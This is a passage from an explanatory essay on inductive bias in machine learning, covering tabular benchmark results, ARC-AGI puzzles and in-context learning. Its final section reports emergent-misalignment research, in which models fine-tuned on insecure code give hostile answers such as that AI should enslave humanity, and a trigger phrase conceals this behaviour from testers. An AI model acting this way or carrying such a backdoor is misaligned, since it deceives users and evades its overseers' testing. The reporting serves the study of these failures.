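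Erickson and his co-authors ranked the methods with Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. A lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a method that is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time, and one that is 400 points ahead about 91%. The rating depends on how often a method wins and ignores the size of the win.

The ranking depended on how the researchers used the methods. With ordinary tuning, which tries many settings and keeps the best, CatBoost came first. When each method could also average the predictions from several of its settings, TabM, LightGBM and RealMLP all overtook it. The second version of TabPFN could handle only 33 of the datasets, none with more than 10,000 training rows, but it easily beat the other methods on those. A weighted combination of all the methods did better than any one of them, which is consistent with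 Schurz's case for meta-induction.

Foundation models have since moved to the top of the rankings. The table shows some of the TabArena results from *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026). Improvability is the average percentage by which error would fall if a user switched from a given method to the best one for each dataset.

| Method | Type | Elo | Datasets won (rounded) | Improvability |
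|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | Foundation model | 1910 | 14 | 4.8% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1866 | 3 | 7.0% |
| TabFM+ | System built on a foundation model | 1823 | 8 | 5.8% |
| TabFM | Foundation model | 1780 | 8 | 6.1% |
| RealMLP, tuned and averaged | Neural network | 1474 | 0 | 14.3% |
| LightGBM, tuned and averaged | Boosted trees | 1404 | 0 | 16.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned and averaged | Boosted trees | 1394 | 0 | 16.1% |

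The leading method came first on about a quarter of the datasets. It beat the best method that isn't a foundation model on 96% of the test splits, but beat TabFM+ on only 57%. Which system is best on average depends on how the results are averaged. TabFM, which Google released in June 2026, won more datasets than the standard TabPFN-3.5 and has a better improvability score, but a lower Elo rating. Jäger and colleagues trace most of the gap in improvability between TabPFN-3.5 and TabFM+ to two datasets, one on contaminants in hazelnut spread and one on bankruptcies in Poland. All the leading methods are nearly perfect on both, so a tiny difference in accuracy is a large share of the remaining error.

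Such leads can be short-lived. In May 2026, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported that the model's Thinking version led every individual model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 points, and AutoGluon, which combines many models, by more than 100. By September, TabFM and a new version of AutoGluon were ahead of it.

These figures come from Prior Labs, which sells TabPFN, and some of its staff help maintain TabArena. The datasets and code are public, so others can check the ranking, but the company keeps secret how the Thinking version works.

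### A prior made of artificial tables

TabPFN is an unusually clear case of a learner whose designers chose its prior. They wrote a program that generates artificial tables with random dependencies between the columns. For each table, the network receives most of the rows with their labels and predicts the labels of the rest, and training adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. When a user later supplies a real table, the weights stay fixed. The network takes the labelled rows as input and predicts the missing labels directly, much as Bayes' rule would if the generating program were the prior.

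TabPFN-3.5 is fast to use. On TabArena, it needed a median of about two seconds per 1,000 training rows, whereas tuning RealMLP took about 49 minutes. The comparison excludes TabPFN's initial training, which its developer did once for all users.

The way the network represents a table also contains assumptions. TabPFN-3.5 records each value's rank within its column as well as the value itself. Replacing incomes with their logarithms doesn't change their ranks. In the flour and milk example, switching from quarts to gallons changed what a linear model learned. That switch wouldn't affect a learner that used only ranks, but such a learner couldn't detect that one income was ten times another. TabPFN-3.5 has both ranks and values, and training determines which it uses.

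Jäger and colleagues also changed the generating program. Earlier tests had shown that foundation models did poorly on tables with many columns, on columns with very many categories, and on *grouped* data, where new cases come from a group absent from the training data, such as a different hospital. The new program produces more tables of these kinds, and TabPFN-3.5 does better on them than its predecessor. The new prior may account for some of the improvement, but the designers also doubled the width of part of the network and revised how it processes its input, so the comparison can't show how much. They also chose the changes after seeing where earlier models had failed, which is a sensible way to improve a product but makes the same tests a weaker guide to how the model will do on kinds of tables nobody has thought to include.

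### Where other methods win

Those earlier tests come from *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026), which assembled 142 datasets and split each one into training and test rows to match its intended use. Most benchmarks choose the test rows at random from the same collection as the training rows. This suits an investigator who wants to find fraud among last year's transactions. But a bank that wants to stop fraud next month needs a test on transactions that come later than all the training data, even if the table is the same.

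Foundation models did significantly better than all the other methods on half of these datasets, and at least one foundation model matched the best other method on a further 20%. The older methods clearly won on the remaining 42 datasets. No single model dominated, and the most successful, TabICLv2, came first on 19% of the datasets.

The older methods seemed to have an advantage on data that change over time, on tables with many columns and on columns with many categories. But such datasets also tend to be large. For example, 57% of the datasets split by time had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. When Purucker and colleagues analyzed all these properties together, only large size and grouping still had a significant effect. They used the foundation models without adjusting them to each dataset and tried only 25 settings for each of the older methods. More tuning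 of either might change the result.

The September model narrows these gaps. Jäger and colleagues rank it first overall on this benchmark, though tuned neural networks still lead on grouped data, data split by time and large datasets. On grouped and time-split datasets with up to 100,000 rows, the model matches the best alternatives.

Comparisons within a single field also give mixed results. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets about whether borrowers default, and on 6 of 7 about how much lenders lose when they do. In medicine, *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that XGBoost scored higher than TabPFN-3 on two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.819 against 0.792) and eICU (0.792 against 0.759). TabPFN-3 scored higher on diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease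 (0.901 against 0.885), but both differences are smaller than the reported variation between runs.

The number of classes can change how learning systems rank. In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) found that their model had a much better average rank than a tuned version of TabPFN on 24 datasets with two classes, but didn't rank above it on 14 datasets with more than two.

### Benchmarks and the no-free-lunch theorems

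These results do not test the no-free-lunch theorems. A method's 500-point lead does not refute them, nor does the fact that no method wins everywhere confirm them.

If TabArena's labels came from the equal-weight draw that the theorems assume, and predictions were scored only as right or wrong, every method would have about the same rating. The large gaps between ratings show that the datasets are nothing like an equal-weight sample. This is expected, because people collect and publish tables when they think the columns will help predict the label, and TabArena's curators also rejected any dataset that didn't come from a real prediction problem.

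The mixed results do not confirm the theorems, which are proven and would be just as true if one program had won on all 51 datasets. Anyone could still use Putnam's construction to make a 52nd on which that program failed. Benchmarks do provide evidence about whether a program will win on the next table that a hospital or bank collects, but only to the extent that the table resembles those in the sample. Purucker and colleagues show how easily that resemblance can fail. When they replaced the proper test for two grouped datasets with a random split of the rows, the order of the methods changed drastically.

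### Puzzles with an unstated rule

General-purpose language models have to handle many kinds of data besides tables. One test of how they generalise is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. With ten colours, even a three-by-three grid can be filled in a billion ways, so a random guess is almost certain to be wrong.

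According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, people averaged 60%. OpenAI's general-purpose models went from 3.0% in May 2025 (o3) to 92.5% in July 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, also a general-purpose model, scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The examples in a puzzle can fit more than one rule. If the output always keeps only the largest shape, and that shape is always the one furthest to the left, then "keep the largest" and "keep the leftmost" both fit. The designer can add an example that separates these two rules, but a finite number of examples can't exclude every rival. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and that the designers kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. The test therefore selects puzzles on which at least two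 people prefer the same rule as the designer. A high score shows that a model's inductive bias agrees with those people's on puzzles of this kind, but it is not evidence that the preferred rules are simplest in any absolute sense.

A model can also score low either because it finds several rules that fit and chooses an unusual one, or because it finds no rule that fits. Only the first reflects a preference among rules. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system by the company Poetiq that has a language model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, checks the result and corrects the errors. A system like this can score higher by searching better, even if the underlying model ranks the rules it finds in the same way. Such improvements may explain much of the rise from 3.0% to 92.5%. Researchers could separate the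 two causes by asking models to state their rules and counting how many wrong answers came from rules that fitted every example.

Designers can also build in a bias that suits the puzzles. In *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (September 2026), the company Cognizant reported training a network with only 75 million weights on this type of puzzle. The design preserves the two-dimensional layout of the grids, and training included altered copies of the examples. The network solved about 76% of a public set from ARC-AGI-1 after roughly four hours of training and evaluation on one processor. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved about 17%. A well-chosen bias can substitute for a great deal of size and data, but in this case much of the advantage disappeared on harder puzzles in the same format.

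*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* cites a more general version of this point from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that building in our own ideas of how we think doesn't work in the long run. In image recognition, one of his examples, networks that assumed little more than convolution greatly outperformed earlier systems with hand-designed features. Designs with even less built-in structure have since largely replaced those networks. This history favours learners that get more of their bias from data, though they still start with some bias.

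ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Its scores depend on both the model and the software around it, known as a *harness*. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports an early test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness handmade for one game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8%, but OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. A rule learner would do the same, though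 the model's weights alone don't account for this if so much depends on whether it can keep its notes.

Practice also complicates these comparisons. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format had become public, and that its gain over the previous model was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. This pattern is consistent with practice on similar games, but a single private test can't establish how Anthropic trained the model.

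### Memorising tasks and learning to learn

Researchers can more easily test whether a model is working out a rule or recalling a similar task when they control everything it has seen. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, ran such a test on *in-context learning*, in which a trained network learns from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. They gave each transformer a fixed number of training tasks, D, and varied both D and the length of training, N. TabPFN also learns in context, but its designers can generate as many new tables as they like.

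In one of the three settings, each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls. The network is given a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next ball. Either of two strategies could succeed in training. A *memorising* predictor assumes that the balls come from one of the D urns used in training and infers which one. A *generalising* predictor assumes that the urn could have any mix of colours.

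For a small example, suppose that there are only two colours and two training urns, one with 30% red balls and one with 90%. The network now meets a new urn, and six of the first ten balls are red. The memoriser gives the 30% urn a probability of about 77%, and so puts the chance of another red ball at

0.77 × 0.3 + 0.23 × 0.9 ≈ 44%.

The generaliser, which starts with equal weight on every possible mix, puts the chance of red on the next draw at (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 58%. After 100 draws with 60 red balls, the generaliser predicts 60%, while the memoriser gives odds of about 150,000 to 1 in favour of the 30% urn and predicts 30%. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly. If the urn were one of the two from training, the memoriser would do better because it would soon identify which one.

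Wurgaft and colleagues found that the transformers behaved mostly like one or the other of these predictors in the urn setting, in fitting straight-line relations and in classifying items. Networks memorised when trained on few tasks and generalised when trained on many. Those trained on an intermediate number generalised at first and later switched to memorising, so longer training made them better on the tasks they had seen and worse on new ones.

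The authors explain this as a balance between fit and complexity. They give the memorising predictor M and the generalising predictor G the log odds

log [P(M) / P(G)] = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is the memoriser's advantage in average error on the training tasks, and ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The numbers α and γ describe how quickly evidence builds up during training, and β sets how the complexity penalty grows. The generaliser needs the same short program however many urns there are, but the memoriser has to store every urn, so ΔK increases with D. Early in training, when N is small, the penalty favours the generaliser. Later, the memoriser's better fit can outweigh the penalty.

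Setting the log odds to zero gives the time at which a network changes strategy:

N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, for instance, doubling the penalty with ΔL unchanged would quadruple the time. With enough different tasks, the change might never happen in practice. Wider networks memorised more and had a smaller fitted penalty.

With only the three adjustable numbers for each setting, the formula predicted the transformers' answers very closely, including answers for combinations of D and N that the researchers hadn't used to fit those numbers. For the straight-line tasks, it accounted for an average of 97% of the variation. This is strong evidence for the formula in these settings, where two strategies explain nearly everything. Wurgaft and colleagues mention a task with four plausible strategies as a next step. They also see a crucial weakness in their assumption about how compressed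 size relates to what is complex for a transformer. The close fit was also only for sequences from the training urns.

The result resembles the earlier question of whether rule and exemplar learners follow two procedures or one procedure with different settings. The same network design would look like a memoriser to a tester who saw it trained only on a few tasks, and like a generaliser to one who saw it trained only on many. The formula describes both cases because it takes the network's training history as an input. Knowing a network's architecture is therefore not enough to assign it a single inductive bias.

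### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often adapt a trained language model to a particular job by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The examples usually fit both a narrow hypothesis about what the model should do and a much broader one. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and his colleagues tested which one a model adopts. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. These examples fit the narrow hypothesis "write insecure code when someone asks for code" and the broader one "act against the user's interests".

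The fine-tuned model often behaved as the broad reading predicts. On eight questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. The original model never gave such answers to these questions. The researchers had selected the eight questions because they brought out the effect, and the rate was lower on a wider set. Most answers were still ordinary, so the model hadn't simply replaced one rule with another.

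Two controls help narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, so programming examples alone don't produce it. Fine-tuning on insecure code didn't have it either when the user had asked for the code for a class on computer security. The answers contained the same kind of flaws, but the request gave them an innocent purpose, so the model's generalisation depended on what the examples suggested about the intention behind the code. This also counts against the explanation that any further training on bad code makes a model forget its earlier safety training. Betley and colleagues also compared their model with one they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests more often, so it hadn't just become more compliant.

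Later work tried to explain why a model would prefer the broad reading when the narrow one fits just as well. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) looked for patterns of activity inside the network that changed with fine-tuning. The most important one was also active when the model read text by or about morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern produced harmful answers, and suppressing it reduced them. On this account, the model had already learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and a little fine-tuning was enough to bring that behaviour out.

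In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and their colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice, with a penalty for any change in its answers on other subjects. The model learned this narrow rule, so the network is able to represent it. But the broad solution, which also changes answers on other subjects, fitted the training examples better for a given amount of change in the weights and was more robust to random changes in them.

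The two explanations are compatible, because starting weights can act as a prior, as in the flour and milk example. If a language model already has a pattern for "harmful character", strengthening that pattern may take a smaller change than building a new rule that applies only to code or only to medicine. The broad rule would then be simpler because of what the model already knows. The narrow rule might be simpler for a learner without that pattern, just as our colour words would seem complicated to a speaker who grew up with "grue".

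Betley and colleagues also showed that a condition in the training data can limit the effect to prompts that meet it. They fine-tuned a model on examples in which the code was insecure if the request contained a trigger phrase and secure otherwise. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present and almost never when it was absent. As with "saferous", a tester who didn't know the condition would miss the problem.
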